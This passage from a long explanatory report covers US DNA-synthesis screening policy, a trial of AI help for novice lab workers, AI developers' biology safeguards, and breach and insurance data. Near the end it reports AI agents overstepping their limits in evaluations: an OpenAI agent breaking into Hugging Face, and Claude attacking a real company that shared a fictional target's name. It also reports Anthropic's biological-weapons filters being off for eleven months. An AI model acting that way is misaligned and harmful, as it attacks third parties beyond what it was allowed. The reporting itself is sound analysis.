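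The largest change is who judges the screening. Under the old framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, will set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test the tools and suppliers itself. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organizations. If NIST does this well, it will solve much of the problem that Beal and Alexanian described.

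The penalties are also more serious. A researcher who commits a violation can immediately lose federal funding and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. A university therefore has good reason to control its laboratories' purchases centrally instead of relying on each scientist to consult the list.

NIST may not be ready in time, because its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said the agency had a lot to do in a short time without being sure of the money. His comments come from *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a news report in *Science*. A future administration can also revise the policy, as this administration replaced the previous one.

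### Who is still not covered

The policy covers only people and organizations that take federal research money. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal review, cites estimates that about three quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding, but notes that no official figures exist. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States receives no federal funding.

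Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes they will, but nothing requires them to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This is a serious limitation, because someone who wants DNA to hurt people is unlikely to buy it with federal funds.

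Only Congress can close this gap nationally. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that supports universal screening, the bill would make screening mandatory for every supplier that sells to American customers and back this with audits and adversarial tests. The House of Representatives has its own bipartisan bill. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Legislators in New York and California have also introduced state bills.

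The table compares the main rules and proposals. Most of the foreign entries follow Mehta and Hopkins.

| Measure | Who has to screen | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Buyers can lose federal funding | In full force from October 2027 |
| US Senate bill (Cotton and Klobuchar) | All suppliers to US customers | Audits and adversarial tests | Introduced in January 2026 |
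| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Audits by member states, and fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK screening guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | None | Published in October 2024 |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | A regulator would work out the details | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

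The European proposal is the broadest of these, since it would apply regardless of who pays for the research, but it leaves much to later legislation. *Closing the implementation gap*, a 2026 paper on implementing the proposal, recommends that the European Commission adopt an existing international standard, ISO 20688-2, as the default test of compliance and have accredited outside auditors check compliance. Suppliers that sell in several countries would then have a single set of requirements to meet.

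Standards are easier to write for screening tools than for customer checks. NIST can score a tool on whether it flags test sequences, but deciding whether a customer has an honest purpose takes judgement. EBRC (2025), an American consortium for research in engineering biology, told the government that customer checks and reports to law enforcement had no measurable standards. A supplier could therefore use an excellent screening tool and still be careless about its customers. EBRC proposed that suppliers publicly declare that they follow the recommended practices. Customers and funders could then hold a company to its declaration, but the new policy is moving away from this kind of self-assessment.

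### The dispute over mandatory screening

Support for a legal requirement is unusually wide. People from the life sciences and national security signed an open letter in favour of one, published on June 3, 2026 and reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), one of the letter's organizers, adds that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The AI companies have an interest in safeguards that somebody else has to operate. The manufacturers' support is more telling because they would have to do the screening, though those that already screen would gain from a law that made their competitors do it too.

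The cost of screening worries small suppliers most. In a hypothetical example, employing an expert at $100,000 a year to review doubtful orders adds 50 cents to each order for a supplier that fills 200,000 a year, but $50 for one that fills 2,000. Mehta and Hopkins, who favour mandatory screening, acknowledge that such rules can entrench big companies. They propose a larger market in outside screening services, so that small suppliers can share experts. IBBIS and another project, SecureDNA, already offer free software. SecureDNA also encrypts orders before comparing them, which helps with customers' worry that screening might reveal their commercial secrets.

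Even when screening software is free, suppliers must pay someone to follow up flagged orders, and scientists' experiments wait in the meantime. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, include low cost and little delay for legitimate customers among their goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They also want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by then, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. Even if the field meets the 80% goal, up to a fifth of suppliers might not be screening both orders and customers.

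Opponents of a national law can also object that customers may order from abroad. Mehta and Hopkins reply that the law can cover every company that sells to Americans, including foreign ones. American buyers account for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, so few large suppliers could afford to lose them. They think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide, because some companies would screen all their customers once they had to screen the American ones.

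The reply addresses the fear that American suppliers would lose business to foreign ones well, since both would face the same rule. It is weaker on security, because a foreign supplier could screen its American orders and still ship all its other orders unscreened. An outbreak that begins in another country can reach the United States, so the American law would work much better if the EU's proposal also passed and China introduced a rule of its own.

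Benchtop synthesisers are harder to control because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees each order. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, who worked on the *Science* study, favoured checks on who buys the machines as one of several layers of control. The 2024 framework covered such sales. The 2026 policy also requires the machine to block any job that a verified screening tool has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use.

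That requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, noted that many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but does not require it, so an older machine may keep its weakness until somebody replaces it. Even without a law, a university can list the synthesisers it owns, restrict who can use them and retire the ones that cannot screen.

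Gronvall also objected more broadly that synthetic DNA is only one way to obtain a dangerous pathogen. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. This is a good argument against relying on screening alone, but a weaker one against making it mandatory, because screening costs little compared with a pandemic and most large suppliers already do it.

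## Laboratory skill as a barrier to biological misuse

Patchy checks on DNA orders seemed tolerable for years partly because some experts thought few buyers could do anything dangerous with the DNA. The same belief makes it easier to accept that most biological research is published openly. Anyone can read how a scientist did an experiment, but few readers could repeat it. Much of what they lack is tacit knowledge, which *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) defines as skills and insights that people have but find difficult to document or teach. For example, a baker can feel when dough is ready but can't convey that skill in a recipe.

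A low-skilled criminal can leave much of a computer break-in to an AI agent, because the work all happens on computers. A language model can advise someone doing laboratory work, but it can't do that work itself without robots. If friction still protects anyone in the cases covered so far, it is most likely to do so where the misuse requires laboratory work.

### Scores on written tests

In 2025, AI models overtook experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, which scientists normally learn through practice. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio developed the test with the Center for AI Safety and left out explicitly hazardous material. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, the leading model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialties.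 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts, according to an article by one of the people who later ran a laboratory trial, published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Newer models have done better still. On SecureBio's companion test on human pathogens, a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 61% for Beam, a model released in the autumn. Downloadable open-weight models are only somewhat weaker. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that one of them roughly matched the experts on both tests, although Meta had built it for programming.

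Models can also give beginners some of this ability, at least for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and outperformed experts. Researchers call this kind of improvement uplift.

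### The Active Site trial

Active Site, an American non-profit, tested whether the uplift extends to a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

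For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to the laboratory five days a week for four hours a day. They received safety training but no technical instruction. They attempted five tasks that represented virology skills, and could try each one as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial, the team registered its main question, which was how many people in each group would finish three core tasks.

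For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. Thirty were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology.

| | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Success rate the team assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
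| Median forecast | 27% | 12% |
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 people (5.2%) | 5 people (6.6%) |
| Finished one particular core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Access to AI made no significant difference to the main result, and the two groups' totals differed by only one person. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, with medians of 40% for the group with AI and 30% for the group without it. People who have done this work for years may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

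So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight, but it suggests a very large effect was unlikely.

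There were also signs that AI helped with parts of the work. The team tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on the core task in the table's last row. Among people who attended nearly every session, its advantage on that task was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but with so many comparisons, one or two could look significant by chance.

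The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the study and might have welcomed a reassuring result. It was consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The main question was registered in advance, and the assessors did not know who was in which group, which left little room for bias.

### How both results can be true

Experts write the questions in the virology test, using precise technical language and including the facts that matter. A beginner in the lab may not know which facts matter and may not recognize a wrong answer. Some participants also made limited use of the models' abilities; for example, four in ten of those in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But heavier users did no better on the one task where the team could check this, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

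Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone's hands may teach a manual skill better than reading an explanation. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Even excellent advice can have little effect if carrying it out is the harder part. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of beginners come up with a sound plan without AI and one in ten of those can carry it out, so 5% succeed. If AI gives 90% of beginners a sound plan but doesn't improve their practical skill, 9% succeed. A written test would show a gain of 40 percentage points, while a laboratory trial with 77 people in each group would show about three extra successes, which could easily be chance.

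The example assumes that the models gave good advice, but in 2025 they often did not. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported on a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that they coped much worse than newer models with poorly written questions. Part of the failure that looked like a lack of practical skill was therefore due to bad advice, which is easier to fix than a lack of skill.

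### Evidence from newer models

The trial's participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. These models are now several generations old. The 43.8% virology score and the study by Zhang and colleagues are also based on models that have since been surpassed. The written results are therefore probably too low for current models, and the laboratory result may also be too low.

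Better models still have trouble with some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. The criteria were based on what the scientists had decided, which may not have been the only good choice. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, so this weakness may not last long.

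Working scientists report a similar difference between desk work and laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it does not help as much in the laboratory.

Anthropic gave teams that included specialists 16 hours to plan a difficult scientific project with the help of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. According to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the work would have taken an estimated 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. The model saved a lot of time on reading and computation, and in the biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without it. But no plan scored above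 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

General models have also become useful for biological design, which used to require specialized software and people trained to use it. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) reports that Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. Of the 211 designs tested in a laboratory, 17 (8%) bound to their targets. This weakens the protection that came from having few people who could design proteins. However, someone still has to make and test the proteins, and most of the designs tested did not work.

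Some developers of biological design tools withhold details to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether general AI agents can re-create such tools from partial public information. AISI expects agents to get better at this, which would make withholding details a less effective safeguard.

Automation could eventually remove some of the manual work too. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, thinks such laboratories can reduce the expertise their users need. But people built this one, prepared its materials and dealt with some equipment failures. The published demonstrations also involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals. An untrained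 user would rely on the tacit knowledge of the staff, who could refuse to run a suspicious experiment.

### Developers' assessments and safeguards

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model passes the first if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It passes the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had passed only the first, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the thresholds, again with some uncertainty.

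The first judgement concerns people with some training and models about a year newer than those in the Active Site trial, so it need not contradict the trial. It is also precautionary and doesn't mean that anyone has watched a beginner succeed. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not passed the second threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have shown that it had.

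*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two forms of the model: Fable, which has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, and the less restricted Mythos, which organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use. The safeguards also obstruct legitimate scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut an earlier Fable model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring risky work in fields such as virology.

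A week later, the company disclosed a failure in these safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic therefore revised its February assessment for known weapons, though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that none of the company's ratings rose above "low". The danger is limited because the exchanges were with contractors rather than the general public. But Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so the safeguard itself had a dormant weakness.

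As with re-identification, a company's filters do not cover open-weight models. If those models keep improving, the need for practical skill and controls on materials will have to provide more of the protection.

The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". That wording could also cover legitimate research with a possible military use. Still, a lack of basic laboratory skill would not have stopped these users, and American universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

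### What each side would accept as proof

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio think biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on inexperience as a barrier to misuse. They distinguish basic skills, which a person can learn in weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years, and think the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills. They point to the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter biological engineering competitions every year.

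Most of those students, however, have teachers and a working laboratory. Almost none of the trial's participants finished the core tasks after eight weeks without a teacher. But the trial also partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet-only group completed one task that the organizers had expected to be difficult because it depends on hands-on skill, which suggests that "practical skill" covers more than one barrier.

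People who think practical skill is still the main barrier can cite the trial's main result and the poor plans produced with Mythos 5.2. Hong and colleagues more cautiously conclude that written tests may overstate how much models help beginners, but they warn against using their own result as a worst-case estimate. They want further tests in physical laboratories, with better training in how to use AI.

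Both sides could learn most from a repeat of the trial with current models. Rodriguez and colleagues blame part of the 2025 result on bad advice and expect that a repeat could show more uplift. If it did not, their explanation would look much weaker. On the other side, METR's author gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would clarify what policymakers should do. In a group of 77, that is about 12 more successes, too many to dismiss easily as chance.

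After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. (A major outbreak here means at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and accidents count.) They said their median would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the other group. A fivefold difference in laboratory success would therefore roughly double the original estimate, presumably because skill is only one obstacle. For example, the trial supplied materials and equipment that an attacker would have to obtain.

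Forecasters predicted a success rate with AI of only 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because most forecasters have underestimated how fast models would improve on written tests.

A trial of this kind is slow compared with AI development. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four leading models while it was running. METR's article therefore proposes two trials a year and urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them. The proposal assumes a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, which it can't do for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

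## What the cases share and where they differ

AI has so far made less measured difference in laboratory work than in any of the other seven cases. In most of the others, the obstacle was reading, searching or programming, and AI now does much of that work.

| Weakness | What kept it harmless | How far AI reduced that friction | Who or what triggered harm | Can the owner fix it alone? | Can anyone undo the harm? |
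|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office files open to too many staff | Nobody thought to look | A lot | Colleagues, in few documented cases | Yes | No, once someone has read the file |
| A faulty government statistics site | Few people had both a reason and the skill to break in | A lot | An AI agent | Yes, once it knows of the flaw | Mostly, as the known damage was minor |
| Firewalls with weak passwords | The labour of working through each network | A lot, though guessing passwords was already cheap | Criminals | Yes, usually for free | Partly, as stolen data stay stolen |
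| Old flaws in widely used software | Scarce skill and slow searching | A lot | Mostly nobody yet | Only the software's maker can | Partly, as with firewalls |
| Interviews and posts without names | Hours of skilled reading per person | A lot for detailed text | Researchers, in tests | Only before publication | No |
| Archives too large to read | Years of reading | A lot | Officials who released records, with no sign that AI was the cause | Only before release or theft | Rarely |
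| Patchy checks on DNA orders | Few people could design proteins or use the DNA | Partly | Nobody known | No, it takes all suppliers | No, if an outbreak follows |
| Published biology that few readers could put into practice | Hands-on skill | Little in a 2025 trial, unclear since | Nobody known | It has no owner | No, if an outbreak follows |

### Incidents, experiments and forecasts

Only two cases, the break-in at the Medicare portal and the campaigns against FortiGate firewalls, rest mainly on real incidents in which AI clearly did the work. The exposures at Agder and in the Kennedy and Epstein records were real, but AI probably played no part in them. The evidence on interviews and old emails comes from experiments on real text. In software, the flaws are real, but AI's most impressive break-ins took place in tests. An increase in biological misuse is a forecast, and the best experiment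 so far found no significant effect on its main measure.

An incident shows that something can happen outside a test but rarely how often it will, while an experiment can measure a rate only under the conditions the researchers chose. *Failure got cheap*, Vauda's essay on the economics of AI attacks, describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face. Claude could have reached the internet in all of these runs, and Anthropic found three incidents involving outside systems, or about one per 47,000 runs. In one of them, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional target.

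The problem extends beyond OpenAI's agents. But these cases were evaluations, and at least one gave the model a target to attack. An agent that books meeting rooms should cause such incidents far less often, though nobody has published a rate for that kind of work.

### Repairs and the people who bear the harm

The cases differ in how far the damage can be limited afterwards. A stolen password becomes useless once its owner changes it. An interview transcript published in 2016 still reveals as much about the speaker as it did then, and better tools can only make the speaker easier to identify. Stolen money falls between the two, because a bank can sometimes stop a transfer.

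Many of the people at risk also had no say in it. Students, for example, rarely choose their university's software. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026), one breach at the education platform Canvas accounted for an estimated 275 million victim notices. The centre, an American non-profit, has not confirmed how many of those victims were in the United States.

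An organization that counts only its own losses will repair too little. Suppose, using invented figures, that a university would have to spend €30,000 a year to keep its shared folders in order. If it doesn't, it can expect to lose €5,000 a year, and the people named in the files can expect to lose €40,000. If AI makes exposure five times as likely, these expected losses rise to €25,000 for the university and €200,000 for the people in the files. The university still saves money by doing nothing. Agder's small fine suggests that penalties do not always make an organization bear the losses it causes others.

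### Breaches and losses in 2025 and 2026

If cheaper exploitation were already doing widespread damage, it should eventually appear in national figures. The evidence there is mixed.

The Identity Theft Resource Center counted 1,803 data compromises in the United States in the first half of 2026, up from the 1,732 that Fortune (2025) reported a year earlier. The number of victim notices rose much more, to 471 million, but the Canvas breach accounted for 58% of them. Only 24% of the 2026 notices explained how the attack had happened, the lowest share the centre has recorded, so the count is little help in judging AI's role.

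Losses reported to the FBI rose faster, to $20.9 billion in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). But about 85% of this was fraud, much of it investment scams. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or 4% of the total, although many victims would not know whether a criminal had used it.

Insurance records, by contrast, show that claims per cyber policy fell in 2025. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) summarizes a report by American state regulators, which found that claims rose 20% while the number of policies rose 33%. Losses rose from 48.7% to 53% of premiums, the highest level since the ransomware wave of the pandemic years, but falling prices would raise that ratio even if losses had not changed.

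Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on more than 22,000 breaches, found that intruders increasingly got in through software flaws. The table compares these figures. The claims rates are calculated from the rounded percentages above.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US data compromises, first half of the year | 1,732 (2025) | 1,803 (2026) | +4% |
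| All losses reported to the FBI | $16.6 billion (2024) | $20.9 billion (2025) | +26% |
| Losses in the FBI's data breach category | $365 million (2024) | $435 million (2025) | +19% |
| Claims per 1,000 US cyber policies | About 10.7 (2024) | About 9.6 (2025) | −10% |
| Share of breaches that began with a software flaw | 20% (2025 report) | 31% (2026 report) | +11 points |

The data breach losses look less alarming when compared with the 2023 figure of $534 million. Verizon's sources also change from year to year, and a share can rise even if the underlying number does not.

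A bigger limitation is that most of these figures stop in 2025. Verizon's data end in October of that year, months before Mythos Preview and the FortiGate campaigns. The figures make a sudden general surge before 2026 unlikely, but they can't rule out one after that.

Newer evidence comes mostly from the insurance industry. Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports that businesses are notifying Marsh, an insurance broker, of more cyber incidents. The rise coincided with advances in AI, but that doesn't prove AI caused it.

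*AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), by the cyber insurer Resilience, provides contrary evidence. None of the company's losses in the first half of 2026 came from an AI-specific attack, such as one that manipulates a customer's own AI system. But a criminal who used AI to work through hundreds of badly protected firewalls would not count as AI-specific, because the method of attack was old. Resilience's customers are also large, with average annual revenue of $2.04 billion according to its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), so they are not the obscure targets that friction used to protect.

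Insurers may also be filing AI losses under other names. Allianz, a large insurer, says that most insurers cannot yet track these losses and that many end up as ordinary cyber or product liability claims. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) quotes an Allianz manager as saying that the confirmed cases were "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but nobody can confirm it from records that don't identify AI losses.

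### Unnoticed harm

A sceptic could say that these weaknesses were never tolerable and their owners failed to notice the harm. Agder could not tell who had opened its folders, and criminals were guessing firewall passwords long before language models existed. Verizon found that attackers were exploiting nearly half the flaws on a US government list almost every day. Four fifths of those flaws had been public since before 2024.

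In such cases, the sceptic is right that the repairs were overdue anyway and that AI is only a reason to make them sooner. The sceptic's argument is weaker where older methods barely worked, as with tracing hundreds of pseudonymous accounts at once. Investigators doing that by hand would have taken so long that someone would have noticed.

Whether a risk is tolerable also depends on who bears it. A company may reasonably accept a small risk to its own money. But the people named in Agder's folders never had the chance to accept or refuse the risk to them, so in their case the objection would hold even if nobody had opened a file.

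### AI in the hands of defenders

AI also seems to be helping defenders. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* says that AI-driven defence has limited the size of losses by speeding up detection and response. In an IBM study, companies that used AI and automation for security had breach costs almost $2 million lower. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that the average cost of a breach in Britain fell to £3.13 million. But companies that buy such tools probably spend more on security in general, so the tools may not be the only reason for the lower costs.

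Claims at the insurer Chubb suggest that the benefits are uneven, but not simply split between large companies and everyone else. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Chubb's large customers made about 10 claims per 100 policies in 2025, down from 15. The average claim by a small business fell from about $215,000 to $142,000, while the average for mid-sized companies rose from $619,000 to $759,000.

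Defenders with a backlog may do worse than attackers who have the same tools. Organizations in Verizon's data fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws before the US government listed those flaws as exploited, 30% more than in the previous year. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share fixed this early fell from 17% to 12%. The organizations completely fixed only 26% of listed flaws, down from 38%, and the median time for a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days. These figures predate the 2026 surge in flaws discovered by AI.

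The delay often comes after a problem has been found. When suppliers had weak passwords or wrong permissions on their cloud accounts, it took almost eight months for half of the faults to disappear. Somebody with the authority to fix them had to decide it was worth doing. A software maker that controls its own code and updates is much better placed to fix faults quickly, as Mozilla showed.

Investigating an attack can also cost more than carrying it out, because investigators have to sort through failed attempts that the attacker can ignore. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agent took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and investigators had to find the successful ones. OpenAI used three million hours of computing on graphics chips for its investigation, which outside experts valued at $4 million to $15 million, according to Vauda. Vauda compares this with the less than $20,000 it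 cost to find the old OpenBSD flaw, but the two figures come from different events, so the ratio between them means little.

For people whose interviews are already public, there is hardly any defender to equip.

### When one barrier falls and another remains

Even where AI removes one obstacle, the next may still stop an attacker. Vauda treats an attack as a chain of steps:

chance that an attack succeeds = chance of passing step 1 × chance of passing step 2 × …

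Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a weakness, a 20% chance of getting in through it and a 5% chance of being paid. The chance of all three is 0.1%. If AI raises the first two to 50% and 60%, the chance of all three rises to 1.5%, or 15 times as high, even though getting paid is as hard as before. A remaining barrier therefore keeps the risk low, but the risk still grows as the other steps get easier, unless one step is impossible.

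When the limit is one of capacity, however, the objection is right for as long as that capacity stays scarce. Herley described one such limit, a shortage of money mules. FortiBleed looks similar, since the criminals had far more working passwords than known ransomware victims.

Criminals still seem to find it hard to get paid. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. The FBI tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 fraudulent transfers and froze $679 million, or 58%. But that equals only about 3% of all the losses reported to it that year, partly because freezing works only if the victim reports quickly.

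The difficulty of getting paid also does nothing to stop a curious colleague or an agent like the one in Australia.

The remaining barrier can also weaken. Vauda cites a July 2026 assessment by the British and American AI institutes in which Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, failed all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of software attack. In August, another Chinese developer announced a model that scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on a related test. The second model might still have failed where Kimi K3 did, but a barrier measured in July may need measuring again by autumn.

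The objection is strongest in biology, because someone with good advice from a model would still have to obtain materials and do the manual work.

### The people who sell the remedy

Many of the loudest warnings come from companies that profit from them. IBM sells security services, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes IBM's annual study as the one that security teams "quietly use to justify next year's budget". IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) says that AI-enabled breaches cost about $1 million more than average. The company's British announcement calls the attacks "AI-generated", a much stronger term. An attack could be called AI-enabled if a criminal used a chatbot only to tidy up an email, but the chatbot would not have generated the attack.

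Claims also become stronger as sources repeat them. Verizon's report says that 45% of employees regularly use AI on work devices, "authorized or not". The company's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), changed this to 45% using unapproved AI. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) then said that AI helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of breaches, but 31% is the share of all breaches that began with a software flaw, whether or not anyone used AI.

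The full report is less alarming, and its cover note recommends "refinement, not revolution". Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware work examined involved rare techniques. In a passage quoted by Insurance Journal (2026), Verizon calls AI's main impact "currently operational", meaning that AI automates and scales up methods defenders already know. This assessment fits the FortiGate evidence well, though a more dramatic one might have been better for Verizon's security business.

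Commercial interest is a good reason to distrust percentages of "AI-enabled" attacks. It gives less reason to distrust the evidence in the eight cases, because much of it comes from regulators, government testers and university researchers. Many of the remedies, such as restricting access to a folder or turning on a second login factor, also earn nobody much money. Evidence from AI companies is harder to judge, because a frightening demonstration also advertises how capable their model is.

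Unlike security vendors, insurers lose money if they underestimate the danger. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) contrasts the warning by JPMorgan's chief executive with insurance prices that were still falling in October. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports the same contrast from the rating agency Moody's. If the danger had grown tenfold, one might expect insurers to charge more.

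Falling insurance prices are some evidence against the most dramatic claims. But S&P Global says competition is pushing some insurers to offer broader cover even as losses become more frequent. Insurers also rely heavily on data from past claims, which is a poor guide to future losses if the cost of attacks has just changed.

### Why risk registers miss the change

Many organizations make the same mistake in their risk registers, which list things that could go wrong. Staff typically score each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, and they judge likelihood by how often it has happened before. This works for burst pipes, because old pipes burst at much the same rate each year. It doesn't work for attacks, because their past frequency reflects how much effort they took before capable AI made them easier.

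In the invented entry below, a housing association has 300,000 old emails on a server with outdated software. An attacker could expect to make $3,000 from them. Breaking in and reading them once cost $20,000 in skilled labour and now costs $500 with AI. The association scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and accepts any risk that scores below 6.

| | Before the fall in cost | Afterwards, scored from past incidents | Afterwards, scored from the attacker's cost |
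|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents on record | None in 10 years | None in 11 years | None in 11 years |
| Attacker's expected result | −$17,000 | Not considered | +$2,500 |
| Likelihood | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Impact | 4 | 4 | 4 |
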